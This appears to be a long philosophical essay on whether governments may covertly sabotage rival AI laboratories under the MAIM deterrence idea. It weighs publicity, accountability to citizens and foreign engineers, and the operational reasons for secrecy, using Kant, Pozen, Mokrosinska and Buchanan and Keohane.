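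A judge can learn more by asking the officials what would change their decision. If they would go ahead on the following night, or against a different building, the date and the building are details of execution and don't belong in the maxim. If they would call the operation off on learning that the project belonged to an ally, their rule is about rivals, and they have to write "rival" even if "dangerous" sounds better. If they would stop on learning that the damage would cut power to a hospital, the maxim should include that limit. After enough of these questions, the maxim will be close to the rule the officials are following, and it will usually resemble the threshold rule more than either of the others.

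It also helps to ask whether anyone could break the rule. A reviewer with all the facts could find that an agency had disabled a project below the threshold or caused a forbidden kind of damage, but not that a sincere official had failed to do what he thought would protect the country. Pozen's idea of notice suggests a similar question, whether the director of a foreign laboratory could tell from the rule if his project was at risk.

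The threshold rule does reasonably well on these questions, and a government could announce it and still act on it. Rivals who intended to pass the threshold would guard their machines more closely, but they have reason to do that anyway. Those who intended to stay below it would have less to fear than under a rule covering any project that might become powerful. But announcing the rule doesn't show that other states could reasonably accept it, because unless they have agreed on the threshold by treaty, one government is still judging its own competitors.

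### Publishing the rules and hiding the cases

Second-order publicity is a compromise between full disclosure and full secrecy, in which the rules for acting secretly are public and only individual operations stay hidden. The idea comes largely from the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who discussed state secrets in a 1996 book on democratic disagreement. Thompson later summed it up as "second order publicity about first order secrecy", a phrase Mokrosinska discusses in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018).

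Gutmann and Thompson distinguished deep secrets from shallow ones, as Pozen says the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had done before them. A secret is shallow if citizens know that officials are keeping something from them but don't know what it is, and deep if they don't even know there is a secret. Citizens can challenge the keepers of a shallow secret and demand disclosure, but they are at the mercy of those who keep a deep one. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it.

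His example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, the secret is very deep. If the agency tells several Justice Department lawyers that some kind of assassination plot is under way, only a few more people know, but the secret becomes shallower and the plot may not survive, because the lawyers' main duty is to enforce the law, which forbids assassination. If the president then declares that he will remove the prime minister by any means necessary, thousands of outsiders can start working out what those means might be.

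Sabotage of an AI project would be a deep secret in a country that had never said whether it did such things. A citizen who read that a foreign laboratory's new model was a disappointment would have no reason to connect the news with his own government. If the government had published a threshold rule, he would know that it claimed the power to cause such disappointments, and his representative could ask whether officials had used it and kept to its terms. To make that question worth asking, the government would have to publish at least the following:

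| Subject | What the government would publish | What it could keep secret in a single case |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | What a project must be doing to count as dangerous, in terms its owner can check | How the agency learned that a project had passed the threshold |
| Targets | Whose projects the rule covers, including those of allies and private companies, and which facilities are off limits | Which project it has chosen |
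| Earlier steps | What it will demand or offer first, such as inspections, and when it may skip this | The timing |
| Means | The kinds of damage it rules out, such as damage likely to kill | Its access and technique |
| Decision and review | Who authorises an operation, what proof they need and who checks their work | The evidence |
| Statements afterwards | That it will neither confirm nor deny, and which bodies it will never mislead | Whether it was responsible |
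| Disclosure and repair | When it will publish a case, and what it will do for the victim of a mistake | The remaining details until then |
| Its own projects | Whether the same threshold applies at home | Technical and commercial details |

The threshold is probably the hardest entry to write. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose one in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation with full autonomy, and they concede that a threat tied to an empty label such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not shape anyone's expectations. Their threshold describes an activity, so a laboratory could know whether it had crossed it. But it leaves out the long period in which AI systems do most of the research and people still approve the results, and a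 frightened government is likely to act during that period.

The entry on statements afterwards changes the nature of the operation. Nobody would believe the denials of a state that had published a rule of sabotage and denial, but the state can still refuse to comment. This protects secrecy only if officials refuse every time, even when a laboratory has ruined its own run. If they deny the operations they did not carry out, their silence about the others will amount to an admission. A state with a published policy therefore no longer has to lie, but it does have to accept some blame for accidents.

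Kant's test requires only that a policy could be made public, so a minister could privately conclude that the threshold rule passes and then keep it secret. Luban's reason for actually publishing the policy is that officials are more likely to write policies that could withstand publicity if they expect those policies to be published. The encyclopedia reports this argument without fully endorsing it, but it seems right for sabotage, where the people who word the rule also want to carry out the operation.

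Even when a government sincerely adopts second-order publicity, people outside can read the rules but can't see whether the cases fit them. A state might publish a demanding threshold and disable projects far below it for years, while the public saw only a series of foreign failures and a government that declined to comment. The idea also comes from work on a different kind of secrecy. Sagar, in *On combating the abuse of state secrecy*, lists Gutmann and Thompson among the writers who analyse secrecy in domestic policy, staff consultations and constitutional deliberation, and distinguishes this from the secrecy that safeguards intelligence. Citizens will eventually see the results of a budget negotiated in private, but they may never find out that a sabotage operation took place.

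It is also unclear what justifies the arrangement. Thompson said that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values that count against it. Mokrosinska finds that his two arguments, that secrecy may be necessary and that its rules may be public, do not obviously rest on accountability, the value he uses to argue for openness. She suspects that he relies on an unstated appeal to consent, since he remarks that citizens might agree to secret policies if they had the chance. The sabotaging state's own citizens might agree, but it is much harder to suppose that the people whose project it damaged would.

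Mokrosinska's own solution is that a democracy has to settle by legislation what information citizens need, because people disagree about it. A law that defines what people may know also defines what the state may withhold. The worry is that the state then sets the limits of its own secrecy, but in a 2013 case she describes, published rules constrained Serbia's intelligence agency because it did not have final authority to interpret them. The agency refused to give a campaign group classified information even after the country's Information Commissioner had ordered it to, and the European Court of Human Rights held that its "obstinate reluctance" to obey breached the group's rights.

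### Sidgwick's case for hiding the rules as well

Sidgwick would have advised against publishing even the policy. He held that secrecy can make an otherwise wrong act right, and concluded that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He thought ordinary people would handle such a subtle doctrine badly, and that it might be best if they rejected it while an enlightened few acted on it. Bernard Williams, a twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Luban calls hiding the doctrine of secrecy conspiratorial, and thinks it goes a step beyond Government House utilitarianism.

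Following Sidgwick's advice, a government would teach its citizens and allies that no state may sabotage another's AI laboratories in peacetime, while a handful of officials made exceptions. If the exceptions became known, other governments might read them too broadly and attack harmless projects. The philosopher Adrian Piper has argued that secrecy might be useful even among perfectly enlightened utilitarians. If everyone knew that others kept promises only when they calculated that doing so was best overall, nobody could predict what anyone else would do. States that openly kept their pledges only on that condition would have the same trouble making agreements about AI.

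De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend this view in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They argue that if an act's results determine whether it is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. In *Logically Private Laws*, MacIntosh (2018) makes a related case for some secret laws that work by ambush and that voters would repeal if they heard of them, even though the laws serve the voters' own interests. A mild example from Canada is a little-known pact among party leaders to keep capital punishment from coming up for legislation. They expect that public anger after some horrible crime would produce a law that does not reflect what Canadians really want.

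Not everyone who judges conduct by its results agrees with Sidgwick. Brad Hooker, who judges moral rules by their consequences, replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer in *Publicity in morality* and has long held that moral rules must be suitable for public acceptance. Pozen argues that deep secrecy usually does badly by utilitarian standards. Outsiders who do not know that a policy exists can't criticise it or offer what they know, so bias and groupthink among insiders go unchecked, and dishonest officials have little to fear. Most of the benefits of secrecy do not require hiding the fact that there is a secret. Everyone knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private, and this does not seem to stop them from speaking freely.

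Deep secrets may also come out more abruptly. Pozen's example is Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who telephoned the *New York Times* and exposed the Bush administration's Terrorist Surveillance Program. An official who objects to a shallow secret can argue with many people inside the government, and to some extent with people outside it, without giving the secret away, but one who objects to a deep secret may see no way to stop the policy except to reveal everything. Pozen admits that it would be hard to test any of this with data, because researchers can study only the deep secrets that have been exposed.

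Sidgwick's precaution would also do little to stop other governments from copying a doctrine of AI sabotage. The governments most likely to copy it have strong intelligence services, have studied covert action for decades, and already suspect their rivals of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* has also made an argument for covert sabotage publicly available. A government that concealed its own doctrine now would mainly be concealing it from its voters and legislators, who cannot sabotage a foreign laboratory but could stop the practice.

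MacIntosh would reply that voters should not always be able to stop it. He thinks the public, when it sees clearly, wants a war won or a danger removed, but then loses its nerve. He compares secret laws to the instructions Ulysses gave his crew because he knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer onto the rocks. But Ulysses gave the order himself and knew what it was, so the comparison supports making the policy public. Voters would be in his position if they openly adopted a rule permitting secret operations under certain conditions and agreed not to demand the details of each one. If officials adopt the rule without telling voters, they make for them the decision that Ulysses made for himself.

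MacIntosh holds that secret laws are legitimate partly because a democracy has openly created offices with the power to act in secret, and he relies on elected representatives to oversee them quietly. But the public authorisation can be very general. He finds it reasonable to read the US Constitution as allowing the president to do what he judges necessary to defend the country, which is close to "Do whatever protects us". Luban's 1996 chapter on Kant's test, *The Publicity Principle*, begins from Kant's call for people to use their own understanding without another's guidance. If citizens have authorised only whatever the president judges necessary, they have little to apply their own understanding to.

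### Threats that have to be known

So far publicity has been an obstacle for the saboteur, but Kant also proposed an affirmative formula, that all maxims which "stand in need of publicity" to achieve their end agree with both right and politics. He reasoned that any maxim able to succeed only by being public must fit the public's universal end, which is happiness, and that if it works by removing people's distrust of politics, it must also respect their rights.

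Deterrence appears to satisfy this formula, since it depends on a known threat. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to disable the other's projects "must be common knowledge", meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. On its face, then, a declared policy of sabotage needs publicity to work, and Kant's formula would count it as just.

But an extortioner needs publicity too. He can't collect money from a shopkeeper by threatening to break his windows unless the shopkeeper hears the threat. A careful criminal with one victim would rather the police didn't find out, but a gang that collects from every shop on a street does better if the whole street knows what happens to people who refuse. Kant's ruler, who announces that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion, also gains by being heard. Both threats would satisfy the formula if it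 were read literally.

On the more charitable reading, which relies on the part about distrust, a maxim would earn approval only if publicity helps it by giving people grounds to trust whoever acts on it. Shopkeepers who fully understand a protection racket trust the gang no more than before, because its threat works through fear. A threat to sabotage AI projects also works through fear, but it can contain some reassurance. It gives a laboratory a reason to stay below the threshold only if the laboratory believes the state will leave it alone when it does.

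A promise to spare rivals who comply doesn't distinguish the state from a gang running a protection racket, because the gang also promises not to break the windows of shopkeepers who pay. The difference has to lie in what each demands. The shopkeeper owes the gang nothing, but a state that tells its rival not to build a system for subjugating other countries is demanding something the rival ought to do anyway. If the state instead tells its rival to stay permanently in second place, it is demanding something it isn't owed, as the gang does. One sign of which kind of demand the state is making is whether it accepts the same limit itself.

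Critics of MAIM have made a similar charge. Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state which threatens to sabotage such a project is trying to preserve a balance of power. In their view, the state racing for superintelligence is the extortioner. That is a good reply if the project is a bid for dominance. But they also think states cannot rely on each other's assurances. Russia, they say, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. If no such promise is credible, then every project that gets far enough ahead is a bid for dominance, whatever its owner intends, including those of the state making the threat. A declared policy can therefore escape the comparison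 with extortion only if it also binds the state that declares it.

### Open threats and deniable acts

Hendrycks and colleagues want a state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage and escalates needlessly. They also recommend better cyberattacks, and see it as an advantage that some of these leave few overt signs. A state could do both by publishing its policy and hiding individual operations, which second-order publicity permits. But the hidden operations would have to contribute to deterrence, and it isn't obvious how they could.

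Sabotage can be useful without deterring anyone. MacIntosh observes that some laws work by authorising officials to stop people, not by warning them. Secrecy suits an agency that wants only to ruin a particular training run, because the target does not need to understand what happened. But secrecy makes it harder to get the rival to decide differently next time, because the rival has to learn that somebody caused the failure and which of its own actions provoked the sabotage. To negotiate, the rival also has to know who was responsible.

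Some invented figures show the problem. Suppose that one large training run in five disappoints for ordinary reasons, and that sabotage, when it happens, always ruins the run. A laboratory thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign agency is trying to sabotage its current run. The run then disappoints. The probability that sabotage was the cause is:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) = about 36 per cent

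So the laboratory will probably blame its own engineers. Now suppose that a rival state has publicly announced its readiness to sabotage, and the laboratory raises its initial estimate to 50 per cent. After the same disappointing result it reaches:

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20) = about 83 per cent

The announcement has made the failure look like a message, as Hendrycks and colleagues would hope. But the laboratory would be 83 per cent confident of sabotage even if the agency had done nothing and the run had failed by itself, so it learns no more from the act than it would from an accident. If two rivals have made the same announcement and the laboratory suspects them equally, it can be only about 42 per cent confident that either one is responsible. Laboratories well below the threshold also have ordinary failures, so they too will conclude that someone has attacked them and will question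 whether staying below it was worthwhile.

MacIntosh thinks that this kind of uncertainty can be useful. His example is a state that officially forbids torture while people suspect that it goes on. The suspicion frightens enemies, and the official position keeps the support of allies who would object to torture. But he wants to frighten terrorists, who he maintains know well enough what they are not supposed to do. An AI developer who suspects sabotage may not know which of its activities provoked it, or whether it was targeted simply for being ahead. The arrangement also depends on deceiving allies about what the state does.

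Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that a victim might not know who attacked it, so deterrence could not work as it does with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, whereas under MAIM states disrupt a project because they see it as an imminent threat. They say the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can trace it. A government deciding whether to spend billions on a project has reason to hesitate if it expects sabotage, even if it doesn't know who would carry it out.

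This argument is sound for the decision to start but weaker for the choice of what to build, because a risk steers people only if they can see what raises and lowers it. If a state visibly disabled every laboratory that handed its research over to AI and left the others alone, developers would soon learn the rule. If the sabotage passes for bad luck, they see only that ambitious projects tend to go wrong, and may respond by spending more on security or trying to finish sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja also address this problem, through the public part of the policy. They argue that states should tie their threats to especially risky activities and say in advance when they would escalate, so that a rival knows what to avoid before any sabotage occurs.

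Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive is sufficient. Laws also constrain people with vague words such as "reasonable". Both comparisons have some force, but nobody takes down a power grid in the ordinary course of business, while an AI company might cross a vague threshold by gradually expanding its usual work. Courts also settle disputes about what is reasonable, and they usually explain their decisions. Hendrycks and Khoja's substitute is continuing dialogue between states, with early acts of sabotage as a last resort to show that a rival has crossed a line. Sabotage can show this only if the state makes clear that it was responsible and why. If it does so privately, the secrecy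 keeps the truth only from the public and other governments.

Their treatment of resistance also conflicts with Kant's. They argue that if a rival ignores warnings and demands for transparency and protects its project against sabotage, other states will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. Kant takes the resistance that a maxim would provoke as a sign that the maxim is unjust. Neither inference is reliable, because a laboratory might protect its systems to hide a bid for dominance or to keep thieves out, or because foreign governments have announced that they may break in. A published policy should not count ordinary security as evidence against a project, because the policy itself will lead some projects to add security.

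MAIM leaves room for a more open approach. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, with which several states together could halt a project. They call this multilateral maiming, but a state that had agreed to such a switch would know who could use it and, if the agreement was properly drafted, on what grounds. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise hope that deterrence will lead to verified agreements, and they recommend talks between states to clarify the thresholds. These proposals would work by reducing distrust, so they need publicity in something like Kant's sense. Deniable sabotage in the meantime makes such agreements harder to reach.

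Hendrycks and Khoja also predict that once national security officials understand the danger, governments will have little difficulty justifying efforts to disrupt a rival's bid for superintelligence, both to other states and at home. If they are right, a government could acknowledge an operation as soon as doing so no longer endangered its sources, and would gain very little from deniability. If it still wanted to deny the operation after that, it probably expected some people to reject its reasons.

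## Identifying who is owed a justification

The people who might reject a government's reasons for sabotage differ in their standing to object. A voter in the saboteur's own country, an engineer whose work the sabotage ruined and a diplomat from a neutral state may all want an explanation, but each would need a different argument to show that the government owes them one. Theories of accountability are attempts to supply those arguments.

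*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) breaks accountability into standards, information and sanctions. Those who wield power and those who hold them to account must both broadly accept the standards, the first group's right to use certain powers, and the second's right to call it to account. Accountability operates after the act, though the prospect of a penalty may restrain people beforehand.

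This definition rules out a common political use of the word. A government that sabotages a reckless laboratory might say it is holding the laboratory accountable. Grant and Keohane don't count unilateral force as accountability, because the two sides share no accepted standard and the attacker has no recognised authority to enforce one. For the same reason, retaliation by the victim doesn't hold the saboteur accountable, though fear of it may make him act more carefully.

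### What deniability takes away

Even if a government has published its danger threshold, deniability removes the information that outsiders need to apply it. Sanctions also fail because other governments can't attribute the act. If they acted on suspicion, they might punish the wrong state, or punish the right one for an operation that met the threshold.

Grant and Keohane think information is probably the easiest of the three components to supply in world politics, because so many people can now publish and check claims. Sanctions are the weak point, since only the powerful can impose them. A small country could rarely have punished a great power for sabotage, so when the great power hides the operation, it takes away most of the accountability the small country could have had.

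Some accountability survives inside the government. A minister who knows about an operation can dismiss the official who botched it, and a legislature can cut an agency's budget. Grant and Keohane find that very powerful states consistently face only two kinds of external accountability. Other governments may judge them badly and cooperate less, and their reputation with the wider public may suffer. Both depend on people knowing what the state did.

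Even when people know about coercion, their objections may have little effect. France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States in 2003 by denying that its attack on Iraq was legitimate, and they failed. A defender of covert action could therefore say that secrecy removes little restraint. But openness also exposes mistakes. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that Shell's Brent Spar rig contained 5,000 tons of oil, far more than Shell estimated. After a campaign that badly hurt Shell's reputation, Greenpeace had to admit its error, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figures. Shell could contest the claim because Greenpeace had made it in public. A laboratory that a foreign agency wrongly considers dangerous cannot contest that judgment if the agency keeps it secret.

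Scrutiny can also deter useful action. Grant and Keohane concede that the fear of bad publicity can discourage bold action that would save lives, and they expect the World Bank, after harsh criticism of its big dams, to avoid building even beneficial ones. An intelligence agency might likewise leave a dangerous project alone for fear of criticism. This is a reason to choose carefully who judges the agency, but it doesn't show that no one should.

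### The saboteur's own citizens

Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who may hold the powerful to account. On the delegation model, officials answer to the people who entrusted them with power, and on the participation model, to the people their decisions affect. When a democracy passes an ordinary law, these are mostly the same people, but when it sabotages a foreign project, the people who suffer the damage are not the ones who authorised it.

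Citizens of the acting state are owed a justification because they delegate power to its officials. The strength of their claim depends on how much discretion they have given those officials. If officials are agents who should do what voters want, an operation that voters would have rejected is an abuse of power. If they are trustees, as Grant and Keohane describe judges and many other officeholders, they may defend an unpopular decision by showing that it lay within their powers and served the purpose of their office. Intelligence chiefs look more like trustees, but they must still be able to show someone that an operation met those conditions.

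The political theorist Charles Beitz doubted that covert action could meet this requirement. Writing after the American scandals of the 1970s and 1980s, he argued in *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem* (1989) that covert means invite the misuse of executive authority, and he asked whether any form of accountability was likely to control it. He cited the Church Committee, the Senate's mid-1970s inquiry into American intelligence agencies, which saw a "basic tension—if not incompatibility" between covert operations and constitutional government. This tension is clear in a sabotage plan, because the officials who want the operation usually also decide who hears about it.

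William Colby, who directed the CIA from 1973 to 1976, defended covert action in the same issue of the journal. He wrote that a democratic society "must have and respect some secrets" even in peacetime. In *Public Policy, Secret Action*, Colby (1989) relied on the constitutional process by which officials make decisions, and proposed that covert action should also be taken in self-defence and be proportionate to the act that made self-defence necessary.

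Beitz objected that Colby stretched the idea of self-defence until it was as ambiguous as the national interest. Sabotaging an AI project would stretch it further, since there may be no hostile act to measure the response against. Colby is more convincing about process. Like MacIntosh, he can say that voters have openly given certain officials the power to act in secret, though voters can still ask whether those officials stayed within the limits of that power.

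Mokrosinska gives a fuller argument for a similar conclusion. Early campaigners for open government claimed a very wide right to know. Thomas Emerson thought it covered everything in the government's possession. Mokrosinska replies that the grounds for the right also limit it. One of those grounds is citizenship. Citizens empower representatives to act for them, so they need to know what the representatives are doing and why. But empowering representatives also gives them authority to decide, and on her account a state that withholds information is exercising that authority.

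This works better for the details of an operation than for what Pozen would call a deep secret. According to one argument Mokrosinska reviews, people may demand information whenever they suspect officials of abusing their power, but they can't suspect abuse in a practice they have never heard of. A limit on the right to know should leave citizens enough knowledge to exercise that right.

Skerker (2018), in *A Two-Level Account of Executive Authority*, draws roughly the same line between disclosure and secrecy as second-order publicity. He concludes that a state can disclose many types of security operation at a general level, but must keep a relatively small number of permissible operations secret because disclosure would endanger its personnel or the operations. To judge AI sabotage, citizens would need to know the rule, whether officials have ever used it, and whether anyone independent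 has found a breach. They would also need some idea of the risk of reprisals, since a rival might respond by disabling data centres that their hospitals use. How far cleared legislators or judges can learn these things on their behalf is a separate question.

Voters may not press their claim to a justification very hard. *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force* tested attitudes by experiment and found that the public has fewer qualms about covert action than democratic peace theorists usually assume. Even people who placed the most value on transparency weighed it against other things. Politicians who expect outrage may therefore be wrong. But tolerating covert action in a survey isn't the same as authorising a particular practice, and voters can't waive the claims of people abroad.

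### The people and firms that sabotage harms

Foreign engineers and companies took no part in the saboteur's constitutional process, so Colby's defence does not justify the operation to them. Under the participation model, they have the most direct claim to a justification, because the operation damages their property or their work.

Foreign targets of sabotage can't rely on a right of citizenship, which holds only between people and their own state. Mokrosinska's other ground for the right to know, human rights, might cover them. On the first of two theories she discusses, the naturalistic theory, people have human rights because they are human, and these plausibly include a right to the information they need to make their own choices. An engineer deciding whether to abandon a method after a failed training run, for example, needs to know that somebody tampered with the run. On the second,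 the political theory, human rights are standards for how governments treat their own citizens. The engineer's claim would then be against her own government, which may know no more about the sabotage than she does.

Mokrosinska defends state secrecy as part of the state's right to rule its citizens. A state has no right to rule foreign engineers, so they have no comparable duty to accept its secrecy.

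Unlike open methods, covert ones also wrong people by manipulating them. Beitz uses the philosopher Robert Goodin's definition of manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the presumed will of the people subjected to it. An air strike on a data centre goes against its owners' will, but they know what happened. If an agency corrupts a training run so that the engineers blame themselves, it also controls what they believe, and they may then drop a sound method or dismiss a competent colleague. Money alone can't repair this, because the engineers would need to learn that the failure wasn't theirs and which results they can still trust. A customer who lost a service would mainly need to know whom to ask for compensation.

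Skerker takes foreigners into account without requiring that they be told anything. He derives the duties of soldiers, police and intelligence officers by asking which tactics everyone affected would have rational grounds to accept. He includes everyone in the world because these professionals may benefit or threaten anyone. Their tactics should lead to security reliably, effectively, proportionately and efficiently. A foreign engineer could rationally accept proportionate interference with an AI project that might kill her and everyone else.

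An official planning covert sabotage has to imagine the consent of an engineer on the targeted project. People ordinarily rely on imagined consent when they can't ask, as when a passer-by gives first aid to someone unconscious. The official could ask the engineer but doesn't, because he expects her to refuse. Skerker could reply that he uses hypothetical consent to define professional duties, not as a substitute for permission. That is fair, but the official is still guessing at objections he has made sure he won't hear, and he has an interest in finding them weak.

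### The target state and its neighbours

The target state has a claim partly because it too is affected, and partly because it has a right to decide its own research policy. As with deterrence, it would need to learn who sabotaged the project and why. If it was secretly breaking a treaty, it has a much weaker complaint about the damage, but it still has reason to ask for the evidence, which the saboteur may have misread. Under Grant and Keohane's definition, a treaty is also valuable because it supplies the agreed standard without which two rivals can only blame each other.

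A saboteur might explain itself only to the target government, in private, which would satisfy one audience at the expense of the rest. Grant and Keohane see a similar risk in informal networks of officials from different countries, whose members can check each other but can also collude against outsiders. If both governments feared embarrassment, they could agree to describe the sabotage as a technical failure, and the project's engineers would continue to blame themselves.

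Third states have a claim to a justification because a rule that lets one government disable dangerous projects could cover their own, and because, as peers, they have to decide how far to trust that government. They need to know the rule and whether the evidence met it, but not how the agency gained access to the project. A third state that the victim wrongly suspects needs more, because it may be unable to clear itself unless the real saboteur admits responsibility.

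### A case made before and reviewed afterwards

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, designed a procedure that would give other states a real part in deciding whether to use preventive force. They think such force can be justified, but only within rules that protect vulnerable countries against wrongful attack without making inaction too dangerous. They are writing about military action, but sabotage that falls short of it relies on the same kind of forecast of a future threat.

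| Stage | What happens under the proposal | What a covert saboteur could do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The state agrees terms with a diverse group of other states | Agree general terms, if it names no project |
| Case beforehand | It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and accepts a later review | Show the evidence to a few allies at most |
| Authorisation | The Council decides, and if it blocks action the state may turn to a coalition of democracies | Authorise itself |
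| Review | An impartial body checks the earlier statements and whether the force was proportionate | Review itself |
| Penalties | States that were wrong pay, whether they supported or opposed the action | Pay nothing unless someone exposes it |

A covert operation could pass the contract stage, because states can agree on a class of dangerous projects without mentioning any particular one. It fails when the state has to present its evidence, because bringing evidence against a named laboratory to the Security Council warns the laboratory. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, are both permanent members, so the target state may well be present and hold a veto.

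The later stages could still take place if the saboteur confessed, but they would work badly. Reviewers are supposed to compare what a state said before the attack with what they find afterwards, but a covert saboteur has said nothing and can choose its reasons once it knows how things turned out. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could put money in escrow before they act, so that a strong state found to be in the wrong couldn't refuse to pay. The agreements that ended the American hostage crisis in Iran in 1981 used such an arrangement. A saboteur could similarly deposit a sealed, dated statement of its evidence with a neutral body. That would preserve a record for reviewers, but nobody could object before the attack.

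Penalising opponents of an attack as well as attackers is an attractive feature of Buchanan and Keohane's scheme. Without such penalties, a government that blocked action against a real danger would never have to explain itself. If the review vindicates the attacker, the scheme would treat the attack as a service to the world, and states that had stood aside might have to help pay for reconstruction.

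*Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta 2018) reviews the main objections to the proposal. Luban argued that any general rule permitting preventive war would license too many wars, and that the necessary institutions do not exist. Others doubt that anything short of a world sovereign could bind strong states. Buchanan answers that states that want allies and credibility have reason to submit. This is plausible for some states and some operations. The fallback coalition would be especially awkward in a dispute over AI, because Beijing would have little reason to trust a panel of democracies to judge a Chinese laboratory impartially.

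Banta criticizes these proposals for neglecting the population under attack. Michael Doyle, who made a similar proposal, wanted decisions to engage the attacking state's citizens and the international community, but said nothing comparable about the people under attack. Buchanan considers them mainly as "innocent obstacles" whom a preventive war may harm. So the engineer would have no hearing under these proposals either, though her government might.

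Lee (2005), in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force*, argues that an attacker who only expects aggression must show that the target is already liable to attack, and that Buchanan and Keohane fail to show this. A review can establish that a forecast was reasonable, but the people harmed could still ask what they had done to deserve it. For AI, the best answer would probably be that their project was already exposing others to a serious risk or had broken a promise. A state that attacked because a rival was ahead would have no good answer.

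### States without free elections

Colby's argument and Mokrosinska's appeal to citizenship both rely on voters who have chosen their government. In a state without free elections, nobody can say that citizens authorised officials to keep secrets from them. If they have a human right to information, it doesn't depend on elections, so they would still have a claim, although they may have no safe way to press it.

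Such a state may still have a lot of internal accountability. In Grant and Keohane's delegation model, either an elite group or the whole people can delegate power. A ruling party can set limits for its intelligence chiefs, demand reports and dismiss those who exceed their orders. This may prevent reckless operations, but it makes the chiefs answerable only to the party. Outsiders have even less influence. Grant and Keohane consider autocracies that fund themselves and depend little on the rest of the world, such as North Korea, very hard to hold accountable.

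Whether a state is a democracy matters less to the people it sabotages. Grant and Keohane warn that even democracies are biased in their treatment of noncitizens, and that the mechanisms that make a government responsive to its voters can work against people abroad. A Chinese engineer whose work an American agency has ruined gains nothing from American voters' power to remove the president. An American engineer whose work China has sabotaged is in much the same position. At most, elections help a democracy justify its secrecy to its own citizens.

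An unelected target government has a somewhat weaker claim to a justification, since it arguably has no right to speak for its people. But those people haven't chosen the saboteur to speak for them either, even if it is a democracy, and the engineers' own claims don't depend on how their country is governed.

### When the project endangers everyone

If an AI project could kill or subjugate people in every country, the participation model seems to give everyone on earth a claim to an explanation. Grant and Keohane are wary of such claims because, if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could demand a seat at meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They also see no global public that could exercise such a right. No legal institution defines one, and in surveys of 70 countries in the 1990s only 15 per cent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the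 world.

A narrower principle is that those who put other people's basic rights at risk owe them a justification. It would survive the petrol example, since a risk of death or domination is very different from a higher price. Both the saboteur and the laboratory would then owe a justification to people abroad, and the laboratory's government would have to explain why it may expose them to the danger. A government that refuses to do so is badly placed to complain that its rival acted without consulting anyone.

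People everywhere would need to know roughly what made the project dangerous and whether the danger has passed, though the saboteur could leave out anything that would help someone copy the work. If the saboteur stays silent, other laboratories using the same method won't know about a hazard that it thought serious enough to justify an attack. A state that sabotages a rival in the name of everyone's safety but never warns anyone else gives people reason to suspect that it was more worried about losing its lead.

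The danger may still excuse the damage. A saboteur could say that it acted as a trustee for humanity because no institution could act in time, but nobody appointed it to that role. Grant and Keohane make the same point about campaigning organisations that claim to speak for the public interest, though they worry less about them because most have no coercive power. A state that can disable another country's computers has a lot of coercive power. Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, the danger counts in an attacker's favour only after reviewers have found its case sound.

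In an emergency, people can usually act without asking first, but they should still explain themselves afterwards. A neighbour who breaks in at night to disconnect a faulty boiler may have no time to wake anyone, but he ought to leave a note. If he lets the family think the boiler failed by itself, they may well reconnect it and light it again.

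## Weighing the operational reasons for secrecy

An intelligence agency that disclosed its sabotage of an AI project would usually lose something, and its officials could give five reasons for secrecy. A target that knew of the operation in advance would stop it, and later disclosure might expose the people who helped. A public admission might provoke the target to retaliate, or amount to confessing a breach of international law. Other governments could also learn from an explanation that a dangerous kind of AI is within reach.

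Officials often group the operational reasons for secrecy under "national security", which makes the case for secrecy look stronger than it is. The reasons justify hiding different things from different people, and most of them stop applying after a while.

| Reason | What the state has to hide | From whom | For how long | Must it deny authorship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | The act, its timing and the way in | The target | Until the damage is past undoing | No |
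| Protecting sources | Who helped and how the agency got in | The target's security services | While the person is in danger or the access still works | Rarely |
| Letting the target avoid retaliation | The official admission | Mainly the public in both countries | Until the crisis has cooled | No, a refusal to comment will usually do |
| Avoiding an open breach of law | Authorship | Other states, courts and legislators | Indefinitely | Often |
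| Concealing what AI can soon do | The method that made the project dangerous | Other governments and laboratories | Until others discover it | No |

The last column matters a great deal for legitimacy. Once the danger has passed, a state that only kept silent can publish its reasons, but one that denied the operation must first admit that it lied.

### Surprise

A bomber crew needs surprise for a few hours, but someone sabotaging a training run needs it for longer, because engineers save copies of a model as it trains. If they discover the corruption on the tenth day, they can go back to a clean copy and lose ten days at most. If they discover it on the ninetieth day, they may lose all ninety. The agency behind the sabotage would prefer that the engineers never find out, because without knowing about it they might abandon a design that would have worked.

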